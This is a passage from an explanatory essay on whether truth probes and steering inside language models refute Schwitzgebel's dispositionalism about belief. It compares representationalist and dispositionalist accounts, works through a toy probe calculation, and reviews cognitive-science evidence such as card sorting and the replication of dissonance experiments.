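# Do internal truth representations in language models refute dispositionalism about belief?

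## The two theories of belief and what a probe reads inside a language model

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. It doesn't require reflection or strong conviction. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* include the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers class belief, along with hope and desire, as a propositional attitude, which is a relation between a person and a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition. Philosophers usually write P for the proposition.

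According to representationalism, believing P consists in standing in the right functional relation to an inner representation with the content P. According to dispositionalism, it consists in having the pattern of dispositions characteristic of someone who believes P. Philosophers developed both theories mainly with people in mind. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, bear on the dispute because researchers can record every number a model computes while it processes a sentence. Researchers have tried to tell from those numbers whether the model is processing a true or a false statement, and some people take the results as evidence for representationalism.

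### Beer in the fridge

Suppose Ana believes that there is beer in her fridge. Eric Schwitzgebel, a prominent defender of dispositionalism, uses a similar case to compare the two theories in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022). According to representationalism, Ana has stored a representation with the content "there is beer in the fridge". When she wants a beer, she retrieves this representation, does a little practical reasoning and walks to the kitchen. When a guest asks whether there is any beer, she retrieves the same representation and answers yes.

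Ana might also represent beer in the fridge while hoping for it or imagining it, so having the representation in her head is not enough for belief. The representation must play what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "belief-like" role, which means it is ready for use in relevant inferences and in deliberation about how to get what she wants. Philosophers sometimes say that such a representation is in her "belief box", a metaphor for this role. They disagree about what form it takes. Jerry Fodor thought that people represent things in sentences of an innate language of thought, while others compare the representations to maps. Fred Dretske held that an organism represents P if one of its subsystems has the function of entering a certain state only when P holds, and is now in that state.

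Representationalists do not usually require a separate stored representation for every belief. Ana surely believes that her fridge contains something, though she may never have considered the matter. Representationalists can call this belief tacit, rather than stored, if she does not explicitly represent its content but could quickly derive it from something she does represent, such as "there is beer in the fridge".

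One could specify the belief-like role using common sense, but psychofunctionalists leave that to cognitive science. They hold that a state is a belief because it obeys the laws that cognitive science discovers about beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) defend a theory of this type in *Against dispositionalism*. On their theory, beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and the laws concern how people acquire, store and change beliefs.

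For the dispositionalist, Ana believes that there is beer in the fridge if she has enough of the relevant dispositions, such as to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, to say yes when someone asks if there is any, and to feel surprised if she opens the door and finds none. It doesn't matter what enables her to have these dispositions. As Schwitzgebel puts it, "Maybe there's a representation really stored in there; maybe not."

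A disposition links a trigger to a manifestation. Salt is soluble because it tends to dissolve (the manifestation) when someone puts it in water (the trigger), and it is soluble even if it never touches water. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, sorts the dispositions that go with a belief into three groups. Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to speak and act. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at the empty shelf or the silent thought "there's beer in my fridge". Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter further mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. The phenomenal group separates this view from behaviourism, which recognised only outward behaviour. A system's dispositional profile is the set of ways it would act, reason and (if it has experience) feel under various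 conditions.

Each disposition holds only when other things are equal. If Ana is stingy, she may tell the guest that she has no beer, but her lie doesn't show that she lacks the belief, because her desire to keep the beer excuses the missing behaviour. People can also match a profile to different degrees. Schwitzgebel's example is a man's name that he could at first recall at will, later could only pick out from a list, and eventually forgot altogether. Partway through, he had some but not all of the dispositions of a person who believes that the man has that name. The dispositionalist calls this in-between believing, and holds that neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is quite right.

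### Surface, depth and ground

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) calls his own theory superficial. In his sense, an account of a property is superficial if it identifies having the property with a pattern in some class of surface phenomena. An account is deep if it identifies having the property with something beneath those phenomena that explains or causes the pattern. For example, a superficial account of being a cat might list four legs, fur, a heart and kidneys, and a tendency to chase small animals, while a deep account might require a certain evolutionary history. If scattered matter congealed by chance into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a cat, the superficial account would count it as a cat, but the deep account would not, because the duplicate lacks that history.

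Schwitzgebel counts inner experience and inference as part of the surface of belief, along with what an onlooker could see. He excludes brain states and what he calls, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, low-level functional architecture. On a superficial account, someone's dispositional profile determines what they believe. Deep accounts, including representationalism, hold that the structure beneath that profile determines it.

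A superficial account can still allow that there is something underneath. A wine glass is fragile, meaning that it is disposed to break when someone knocks or drops it. It has this disposition because of its molecular structure. Its atoms form a rigid network that cannot shift to absorb a blow, so a crack that starts at the surface runs all the way through. Philosophers call the structure that gives a thing a disposition the ground, or categorical basis, of that disposition. Materials scientists can explain why the glass breaks by describing the ground, but this does not show that fragility isn't a disposition. An eggshell is fragile too, but its structure is quite different, so structure is not what the two have in common when we call them both fragile.

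A dispositionalist can also hold that inner representations matter to belief only because, and to the extent that, they ground the pattern of behaviour and dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His behaviour and behavioural dispositions are perfectly normal by human standards, so it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even though we know nothing about what is inside his head. Even if a creature cannot behave like that without human-like representations, a dispositionalist can still hold this view about representations. Schwitzgebel allows that a representation of P might be present every time somebody believes P, but he declines to define belief in terms of it.

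### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model has no obvious place where someone could look up a sentence like "there is beer in the fridge". It computes numbers, and *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the computation step by step, using the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the" (Trout is a baseball player) as an example.

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes a new vector for each token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. The new vector for "plays" can draw on "Mike" and "Trout", but not on "for", which comes later. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in their survey *The Philosophy of Language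 Models* that the model weights each token's contribution by its relevance to the context, so a vector that starts out generic gradually takes on information from the surrounding words. The model uses the final token's vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every token that might come next. In the example, "Angels", the name of Trout's team, should get a high probability. The model then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs again.

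An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a piece of text. In large models the list has thousands of entries, few of which a person can interpret individually.

### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, here truth or falsity, from a model's activations. They write a set of statements and label each one true or false. They run each statement through the language model and save one activation from a chosen layer, usually at the last token, because only that position has received information from the whole statement. They then fit the probe to the saved activations and labels. The probe never receives the text, and fitting it doesn't change the language model. The researchers then test the probe on statements they didn't use to fit it. If it classifies these correctly too, the activations carry information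 that correlates with the labels.

There are several ways to fit a probe. The simplest takes the average activation of the true statements and the average activation of the false ones and draws an arrow from the second to the first. An invented model whose activations have only two numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that four statements give these activations:

| Statement | Label | Activation |
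|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 2) |
| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (5, 4) |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | (1, 3) |
| Madrid is in Japan | false | (1, 1) |

The mean of the true statements is ((3 + 5)/2, (2 + 4)/2) = (4, 3). The mean of the false ones is ((1 + 1)/2, (3 + 1)/2) = (1, 2). Subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives (4 − 1, 3 − 2) = (3, 1). This is the truth direction, along which true and false statements separate in the space of activations.

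The probe scores a statement by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in the truth direction and adding the results, so an activation (x, y) scores 3x + y. The true mean scores 15 and the false mean scores 5, so a reasonable cut-off is 10, halfway between them. The four training statements score 11, 19, 6 and 4, all on the correct side. Suppose the statement "Lima is in Peru", which was not in the training data, has the activation (4, 1). It scores 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, which is above 10, so the probe classifies it as true.

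The score discards much of the information in an activation. An activation of (3, 4) also scores 13, so the probe treats it exactly like (4, 1), whatever other differences between the two statements the activations encode. Truth enters the calculation only through the labels, which divide the statements into two groups, and the method returns whatever direction separates those groups. If every true statement in the training set were also familiar and every false one odd, the same subtraction might yield a direction for familiarity, and nobody could tell the difference using those statements alone.

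### What steering adds

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. Millière and Buckner stress that this is only a correlation. The model might compute the information as a by-product and never use it.

Researchers therefore intervene by steering, which means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction during processing to see how its output changes. Suppose someone asks the invented model whether Chicago is in Canada, and it has the activation (1, 3) at the chosen layer and answers no. An experimenter adds the truth direction, (3, 1), replaces the original activation with the result, (4, 4), and runs the remaining layers. The score has risen from 6 to 16, well past the cut-off. If the model now answers yes, the later layers use something that lies along that direction. If it still answers no, the later layers may not use the direction, or the model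 may hold the same information somewhere else.

The answer could also change because the push damaged the computation, so a careful experimenter tries another push of the same size. Adding (1, −3) moves the activation just as far, since (3, 1) and (1, −3) both have length √10, but it takes (1, 3) to (2, 0), which still scores 6. If that push also flips the answer, we learn little about truth from the flip. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, combine the two methods by training probes and then steering along the probes' directions.

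The two methods correspond to two conditions that, according to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have converged on. The state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. They add that these conditions are not enough, because a representation, unlike a mere cause, can be wrong. Saying that a state misrepresents Chicago as Canadian requires a standard of correctness, which philosophers usually find in the state's function, meaning what evolution or training selected it to do. Dretske's account of representation also includes such a standard.

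### The argument in four premises

With these methods in hand, the argument against dispositionalism goes as follows.

1. Probes find an internal state in language models that tracks truth.
2. The model acts on that state.
3. That state is what representationalists mean by a belief.
4. If such a state explains belief-like behaviour, then the belief is that state, not the dispositions.

If the argument succeeds, a language model's beliefs are inner states. Dispositionalism is a theory of what belief is in any believer, so one clear case of a belief that does not consist in dispositions would refute it. The argument's failure would not refute representationalism, because representationalists could conclude that language models have no beliefs and keep their theory for people.

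A dispositionalist may reject any of the four claims. She can reply to the claim that probes find a state that tracks truth by saying that they have found familiarity, or some other property that happened to go with the labels. Whether she is right is an experimental question, as is whether the model acts on the state, and she has no special stake in either answer. Many people who care whether the model acts on the state have practical reasons. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that if a model represents truth and the representation helps guide its outputs, then measuring the representation could help people predict the model's behavior, and manipulating it could help them change that behavior. Those are good reasons to look inside a model on either theory of belief.

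The first two premises are not enough to show that the state is what representationalists mean by a belief. A representationalist says that Ana has a representation with the content "there is beer in the fridge". A truth probe reads something closer to a mark on whichever statement the model is processing at the moment. Such marks may still be part of what belief requires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that a language model might count as having beliefs only if it systematically tags sentences as true or false and uses the tag to determine what text to output. It also raises the worry that inner states may not be beliefs, even by representationalist standards, if they do not guide behaviour steadily from one prompt to another. A dispositionalist can use these representationalist standards to support her own position.

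A dispositionalist can also question whether the behaviour that the argument sets out to explain shows belief in the full sense. On Schwitzgebel's preferred version of the theory, a system without conscious experience lacks the phenomenal dispositions and is at best an in-between believer. Schwitzgebel proposes a second notion for such systems, "belief*", which requires only the behavioural dispositions and the cognitive dispositions that can be defined in terms of them. If language models have no experience, a state that explains their belief-like behaviour explains at most belief*.

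The main philosophical dispute is over the fourth premise. A dispositionalist can grant that probes have found a state that tracks truth, that the model acts on it and that it is the kind of state Fodor's theory describes, and still say that researchers have found the ground of the model's dispositions, as materials scientists found the ground of fragility. To block this reply, a representationalist has to show that belief is unlike fragility. She can cite water as a precedent. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and most philosophers now say that a liquid with a different structure would not be water, even if it looked and behaved like water. Schwitzgebel has at least once allowed that a discovery could also settle the question about belief. In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he imagined researchers one day identifying the very structure a person has if she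 believes that her daughter is at school, and wrote, "That day, I abandon dispositionalism."

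## The case from cognitive science that beliefs are inner representations

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that psychologists have discovered many regularities in how people sort things, draw conclusions and change their minds, and that these regularities make sense only if beliefs are inner representations. They hold that a theory of what belief is should follow the best explanations of what beliefs do. They don't claim that anyone has looked in a brain and found the structure that would make Schwitzgebel abandon dispositionalism.

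They don't need to persuade the dispositionalist that minds contain representations, since she can agree that the visual system, for example, represents edges and angles. But in their view, she cannot accept that representations explain the core features of belief and still deny that beliefs are representations. So they argue, for each of these features, that representations explain it and dispositions do not.

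### How a belief causes an action

Ana walks to the fridge because she believes there is beer in it, and a theory of belief has to explain that "because". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think dispositionalism can't. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Similarly, a disposition to walk to the fridge won't move Ana until some event in her mind triggers it, such as the activation of a representation.

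The dispositionalist might answer that the disposition itself causes nothing and that its ground is the cause. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then ask what the ground is. Nobody has found a brain area or a kind of brain state that goes with believing that there is beer in the fridge. If the ground is neural, it would therefore be one state in Ana, a different one in her guest, and so on through an enormous list of states with nothing in common. We could learn nothing about some of these states from how the others behave, so it would be a mystery how knowing what people believe helps us predict what they do. If the ground is instead psychological, the obvious candidates are mental representations. The dispositionalist has then conceded nearly everything her opponent wanted, and at the very least the dispute starts to look verbal.

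A dispositionalist could also deny that beliefs cause anything, but then she has trouble explaining inference. If Ana believes that the shop shuts on Sundays and learns that today is Sunday, these two beliefs cause her to believe that the shop is shut. Schwitzgebel himself counts the tendency to draw such conclusions as part of believing.

In a note to *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel takes no position on whether dispositions cause their manifestations. If a vase's fragility causes it to break, he writes, then a belief causes an assertion in the same way. If it doesn't, our ordinary causal talk is mistaken in both cases, and philosophers need to explain the mistake. Either way, the question raises no special problem for belief. He would also consider identifying each particular belief with whatever grounds it in that person. Ana's belief and her guest's would then each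 be a state of the person who holds it, and the two states need not be alike.

This weakens the complaint about the enormous list, because the dispositionalist predicts from the dispositional profile, which Ana and her guest share, and not from the list. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote an earlier, stricter version of Schwitzgebel's proposal, which required the underlying state to come with the right profile in every situation our laws of nature allow. They say no neural state will meet that condition, and they are probably right, but the later note doesn't impose it.

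The dispositionalist can also say that a higher-level property explains an event even when its ground does the causing. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give the example of a sealed flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. A particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to start the crack, but the water's temperature still explains why the flask cracked, because water that hot was almost certain to contain some molecule that would do it. Likewise, Ana's dispositional profile makes it likely that something in her will get her to the fridge when she wants a beer. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that even behaviourists could appeal to the causes of behaviour in this unspecific way, by saying that some state produces the behaviour without describing that state.

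Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that dispositions can explain in a loose sense. Knowing that Barack Obama is conscientious helps us understand why he has no credit card debt. But his conscientiousness isn't part of the mechanism that moves his body, whereas they think his beliefs are. Schwitzgebel thinks beliefs are like personality traits in this respect. The argument from causation doesn't settle this disagreement, because it shows only that something in Ana besides the bare disposition must do the causing. Showing that this thing is her belief takes a further argument.

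In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel also uses causation against his opponents, in what he calls the Problem of Causal Specification. If a belief is a particular representation that causes behaviour, which one caused Ana to go to the kitchen? It might have been "there's beer in the fridge", "there's beer in the refrigerator door" or "there's beer in the usual spot". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would treat this as an empirical question that reaction times could help answer. Schwitzgebel doubts that the mind is tidy enough for the question to have an answer.

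### Two ways to sort the same cards

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's neatest evidence comes from work that Jerome Bruner and his colleagues published in 1956. People work much faster and make fewer mistakes when told to pick the spades and clubs out of a deck of cards than when told to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts. In an ordinary deck, both instructions produce the same pile.

A representationalist can explain the difference step by step. Someone looking for spades and clubs recognises a card as a spade, finds "spade" in her representation of the task and puts the card on the pile. Someone looking for non-diamonds and non-hearts probably recognises the card as a spade too, but "spade" doesn't occur in her representation of the task, so she has to work out that a spade is neither a diamond nor a heart. The extra steps take time and give her more chances to make a mistake. Such differences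 also arise without the word "not". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite work by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, who found that people apply concepts joined by "and" faster and more accurately than concepts joined by "or".

Both sorters are disposed to make the same pile. If a belief about the task were only a disposition to make that pile, they would have the same belief, and it would be hard to explain why one is slower. The dispositionalist could include speed in the disposition, so that believing one is sorting non-diamonds and non-hearts partly consists in being disposed to sort slowly and badly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this still doesn't explain where the slowness comes from.

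A better answer for the dispositionalist is that the sorters differ in more than speed. Suppose someone slips a joker into the deck. The person looking for cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts should put it on the pile, while the person looking for spades and clubs should leave it out. They will also describe the task differently and mutter different things to themselves as they work. Schwitzgebel gives a similar account of the belief that there are eight planets and the belief that the number of planets is one less than nine. The two beliefs involve nearly the same dispositions, but those central to one may be marginal to the other.

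This lets the dispositionalist distinguish two beliefs where she seemed to have only one, but it doesn't explain why one sorter is slower. To explain that, she has to appeal to whatever grounds the dispositions, and she can adopt the representationalist's step-by-step explanation unchanged. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that she is not entitled to it. Representations in early vision are far removed from anything a person believes, but the representation in the sorting case has the same content as the sorter's belief about her task, and its logical structure determines how she performs. Card sorting is therefore better evidence for them than the argument from causation, because it indicates the form of the inner state as well as its existence. But a dispositionalist who thinks that structured representations underlie human beliefs would predict the same result.

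### What beliefs are about

A student may believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although Twain and Clemens were the same man. Philosophers call belief opaque, meaning that replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true report of what someone believes false. They often call such examples Frege cases, after the logician Gottlob Frege.

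According to the representationalist, the student has two mental representations of one man and doesn't know that they refer to the same person. Only one of them occurs in her stored representation about the novel. The dispositionalist can say that she is disposed to answer yes when asked about Twain but not when asked about Clemens. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this difference in behaviour results from opacity and doesn't explain it. They report that Schwitzgebel treats Frege cases as in-between believing, and they think this treatment also takes opacity for granted.

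The dispositionalist can do better by appealing to cognitive dispositions. Someone who believes that Clemens wrote the novel will tend to conclude, on hearing that Clemens is in the next room, that its author is there, but the student won't. The two beliefs have different dispositional profiles, and she matches one much better than the other, which explains why one report of her belief is true and the other is not. But this doesn't explain why her mind keeps the two bodies of information apart, and the representationalist's account does.

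Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a similar point about truth. Beliefs can be true or false, which is easy to explain if they are sentence-like representations, since those can be true or false too. But it is odd to call a glass's fragility true or false, and they find it just as unclear how a disposition to go to the fridge could be. The dispositionalist can answer that a belief is true or false because the proposition we use to pick out its profile is. Ana's belief is true if there is beer in the fridge, because she is disposed to act and reason as though there were. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that dispositionalists could add a theory of this kind, but consider their own explanation deeper. How much deeper it is depends on whether anyone can explain what gives a representation its content, which is a hard problem for representationalists too.

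Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also point out that different attitudes can share the same content. Ana can believe that it will rain, doubt it, hope for it or fear it. For a representationalist, these are different relations to one representation, "it will rain", so Ana should be able to hope or doubt whatever she can believe. People also seem able to believe anything they can say, which would make sense if thought, like language, were made up of parts that people can combine in new ways. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that dispositionalism is consistent with all this, but object that it gives no reason to expect it.

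Schwitzgebel is less convinced that we hold separate attitudes towards a shared content. He describes a nineteen-year-old neighbour who owned a new pickup truck and went to community college because he couldn't afford a four-year university. Suppose the young man generally lived as if the truck mattered more than a four-year university education. Schwitzgebel thinks that saying he believed the truck was more important, valued it more or wanted it more would describe largely the same dispositions with slightly different emphases. That is plausible for the young man, but representationalism still better explains why hope, doubt and belief range over the same contents.

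### Inference and the structure of thought

A belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield conclusions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call this inferential promiscuity and think it may be the best candidate for a feature essential to belief. They argue that unconscious inference depends on the form of a person's thoughts, and they cite an experiment that Carlo Reverberi and his colleagues published in 2012. The experimenters showed participants a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. Participants afterwards responded more readily to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them respond more readily to a 3.

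The difference matches a difference in logic. "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and "there is a 3" together imply that there is an 8, but the same conditional and "there is an 8" do not settle whether there is a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind automatically applies a rule to any pair of thoughts with the form "P" and "if P then Q". Such a rule can work only if thoughts have forms, with parts such as "if" and "then" in definite places.

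Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite semantic priming as evidence that beliefs are inner representations. People who have just read "doctor" recognise "nurse" as a word more quickly than "tree". A standard explanation is that the mind stores concepts in a network, so activating one partly activates its neighbours. The same concepts then serve as parts of whole thoughts. They also appeal to an argument that Fodor made famous. People who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can generally also think that the mouse sees the tiger, as we would expect if they build both thoughts from the same parts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a disposition has no such parts to rearrange.

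In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Mandelbaum add an argument based on how the features of a language of thought cluster. Its sentences would have separable parts, and the same part could fill different roles, as "tiger" can be the subject or the object of "sees". They would also apply predicates to things, include logical elements such as "not" and "or", have abstract contents and support inference. A system could have some of these features without the others. The three argue that the features nevertheless appear together in research on adult vision, on quick and unreflective reasoning, and on infants and animals, which a language-like inner code would explain.

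A dispositionalist can accept all of this. She already counts tendencies to draw conclusions among the dispositions that make up a belief, and she can leave psychologists to find out what produces them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that people draw inferences from their beliefs, so the structure that explains inference must be the structure of the beliefs themselves.

Some representationalists would put less weight on sentence-like structure. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also argues against Schwitzgebel, but stresses that people store beliefs in diverse formats. If some of those formats are not language-like, the evidence about "if" and "not" applies only to some beliefs.

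### Why the theory is psychofunctionalist

None of the arguments so far explains what makes a representation a belief rather than, for example, a hope, and neither does representationalism alone. As psychofunctionalists, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer this question by appealing to the laws that cognitive scientists discover about beliefs.

Ned Block and Fodor developed psychofunctionalism in the 1970s, but for decades its supporters offered almost no laws. The only one anybody seemed to propose was the truism that people act in ways that would get them what they want if their beliefs were true. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute this to a historical accident. Block and Fodor worked closely with cognitive psychologists, while the evidence about how beliefs change was in social psychology, which philosophers mostly ignored.

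Their list includes several laws that few people would guess. People acquire beliefs automatically. Evidence against a belief makes them uncomfortable, and they change their beliefs in whatever way most easily relieves the discomfort. A belief grows stronger when a person repeatedly thinks about it, and may grow stronger even if she leaves it alone. On this theory, an inner state that obeyed none of the laws of belief would not be a belief, however useful it was in guiding behaviour. A person might also have a belief that neither she nor her friends would recognise as one.

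Porot and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The science of belief*, expand the theory's account of how people acquire beliefs. They defend the Spinozan view, that people at first accept every claim they encounter and can reject it only afterwards, with attention and effort. They also cite placebo research, in which experimenters treat belief as something they can vary. In one such experiment, Xiaosi Gu and colleagues (2015) gave smokers cigarettes with or without nicotine and told them, sometimes falsely, which kind they had. Believing that a cigarette contained nicotine reduced cravings more than the nicotine itself did. This is good evidence that beliefs have effects of their own, but weaker evidence about what beliefs are, because telling a smoker that her cigarette contains nicotine changes many of her dispositions at once.

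### Dissonance and its replications

The laws about discomfort and how people relieve it come from research on cognitive dissonance, the unpleasant feeling people are thought to have when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. In the best-known experiment, which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs a quarter-turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them money, either $1 or $20, to tell the next participant that the study was fun. Later, an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. Those paid $20 gave an average rating of −0.05, while those paid $1 gave +1.35.

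If rewards made people like whatever went with them, the students paid 20 dollars should have liked the tasks more than the students paid 1 dollar. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result by the students' beliefs about themselves. Most people believe that they are good. Someone who lies for 20 dollars has a reason she finds acceptable, but someone who lies for 1 dollar has evidence that she is not a good person. She resolves the conflict by coming to believe that the tasks were fun, which would mean that she didn't really lie.

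Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use the same law to explain an example of Schwitzgebel's. A mother insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, yet she feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. She also condemns a friend's parenting because the friend's child smokes marijuana. Schwitzgebel includes this last detail because it seems realistic, and they say that dissonance theory predicts it. In their view, the mother has stored both the belief that her son smokes marijuana and the belief that he doesn't. Talk of teenagers and marijuana activates both beliefs, which causes discomfort, and she relieves it by being hard on her friend.

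Psychologists later replaced the two payments with two degrees of choice. They had students write an essay in favour of something the students opposed, and either reminded them that they were free to refuse or simply told them to write it. Students who felt free to refuse would have no excuse for arguing against their own view, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper reported a very large effect of this kind, with only ten students in each group.

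Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated that experiment, with some improvements, on 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. Two groups wrote essays that, at most sites, argued for higher tuition fees. One group was reminded that they were free to refuse, and the other was instructed to write. A third group freely wrote an essay on a neutral subject. Nearly all the laboratories had measured the students' attitudes at least a week earlier. The reminder made no significant difference to what students thought about the fees afterwards, but students who had argued for higher fees were less opposed to them than students who had written the neutral essay.

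The difference from the neutral essay might mean that both groups who argued for higher fees felt dissonance. It might also mean that people find their own arguments persuasive, which would fit another law on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's list, that merely thinking about a claim strengthens belief in it. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), by members of the replication team, answers critics who think both groups felt dissonance. The critics had noticed that students in the instructed group still rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale, so those students may have felt responsible for their essays. The team replies that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings in the same condition, and that psychologists counted all nine as support for the theory. The preprint *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* objects that the team mentions no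 pilot test. The team did pretest 15 essay topics, though that is not the same as piloting the whole procedure.

Sleegers and colleagues say that they have not disproved dissonance theory, and the 39 laboratories did not repeat the experiment with 1 dollar and 20 dollars. But of the hundred or so earlier experiments of the same general type that Sleegers and colleagues list, most had fewer than 25 participants in each condition. Small experiments often miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. The large study therefore seriously weakens the evidence that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe in most detail.

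Their evidence that dissonance works unconsciously has problems too. In the free-choice experiment, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked about equally, and rank the whole set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported in 2001 that this happened as much in amnesic patients, who could not remember choosing, as in other people. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe the effect as larger in amnesics. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a flaw in the experiment's design. Rankings are imprecise, so someone may slightly prefer one of two items she ranked about equally. She will tend to choose that item and rank it higher the next time, even if her preference never changed.

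Adi Enisman and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments that avoid this flaw and found that choosing does change preferences in healthy people. The claim about amnesics has less support. In *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Depends on Episodic Memory* (2017), Mariam Chammat and colleagues corrected for the flaw and found no change in amnesic patients' preferences when they had forgotten their choices.

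Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also claim that very strong beliefs grow stronger after people receive evidence against them. They cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Festinger and two colleagues describe a small group that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, members became more committed when neither came. Thomas Kelly (2025) studied newly opened archives and concluded that the group soon fell apart and that its leader recanted. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, combines this archival work with research on military conscription and fraternity hazing.

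Other findings have held up better. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe semantic priming as one of the most robust effects in cognitive science, and they distinguish it from behavioural priming, the much-disputed idea that reading certain words changes how people act afterwards. It is also well established that people need extra time to process negation. A meta-analysis by G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) supports the sleeper effect, in which a claim from an untrustworthy source becomes more persuasive over time. They found it mainly when the message was strong and people learned only afterwards that its source was unreliable. So the evidence that thought has structure has held up better than the evidence for particular laws of belief change. Psychofunctionalists need the laws as well, because on their theory a structured representation is a belief by virtue of following them.

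Even if all the laws had survived, many of them could easily be restated as dispositions. If people who believe P tend to feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against P, then believing P includes a phenomenal disposition that few philosophers had mentioned. If they tend to seek out evidence for P, it includes another behavioural disposition. Schwitzgebel agrees that science can change the profiles we associate with attitudes, as research on implicit bias has changed our idea of what a sexist is like. In a 2022 blog post on *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he allowed that scientists might construct the profile for a belief instead of taking it from common sense.

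Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this treatment fails for the sleeper effect, because they can't see why a disposition would grow stronger when nothing triggers it. But ordinary dispositions do this. A rubber band left unstretched in a drawer for ten years becomes more likely to snap because the rubber slowly changes. Similarly, a person's disposition to agree with a claim could strengthen because its underlying basis changes, for example as she forgets where she read the claim.

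A dispositionalist who answers this way gives up part of the appeal of Schwitzgebel's theory. Schwitzgebel usually takes the profile for a belief from common sense, so ordinary people can recognise the pattern, but they would not recognise the sleeper effect as typical of believing something. The more of these laws the dispositionalist adds to the profile, the more she has to rely on psychologists, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do, to say what a believer is like.

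## The case that beliefs are patterns of disposition

Schwitzgebel usually starts from what ordinary people expect of a believer, which *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* calls the dispositional stereotype for a belief. A stereotype, in his sense, is a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with something. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes and four legs, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. The stereotype for being hot-tempered consists of dispositions, such as getting angry at small provocations and taking a long time to cool down after a fight. Being hot-tempered is just matching that stereotype well enough, and Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of believing.

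### Matching a stereotype

People don't need to learn a separate stereotype for each belief. Probably nobody has ever believed that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, but we can easily say how someone who did would act and what would surprise her. Some dispositions in a stereotype are central and others marginal, and no single one is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Someone can silently say P to herself and feel that it is right without believing it, because people sometimes do this with sentences they don't understand or when they are deceiving themselves. How closely someone must match the stereotype to count as believing P depends on the context and on why we want to know.

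Schwitzgebel took the basic idea from Gilbert Ryle. In 1949, Ryle described a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells other people so and objects when they deny it, but he also skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters. If he fails to warn somebody, he may still hold the belief, because he may not have seen her or may enjoy watching her fall in.

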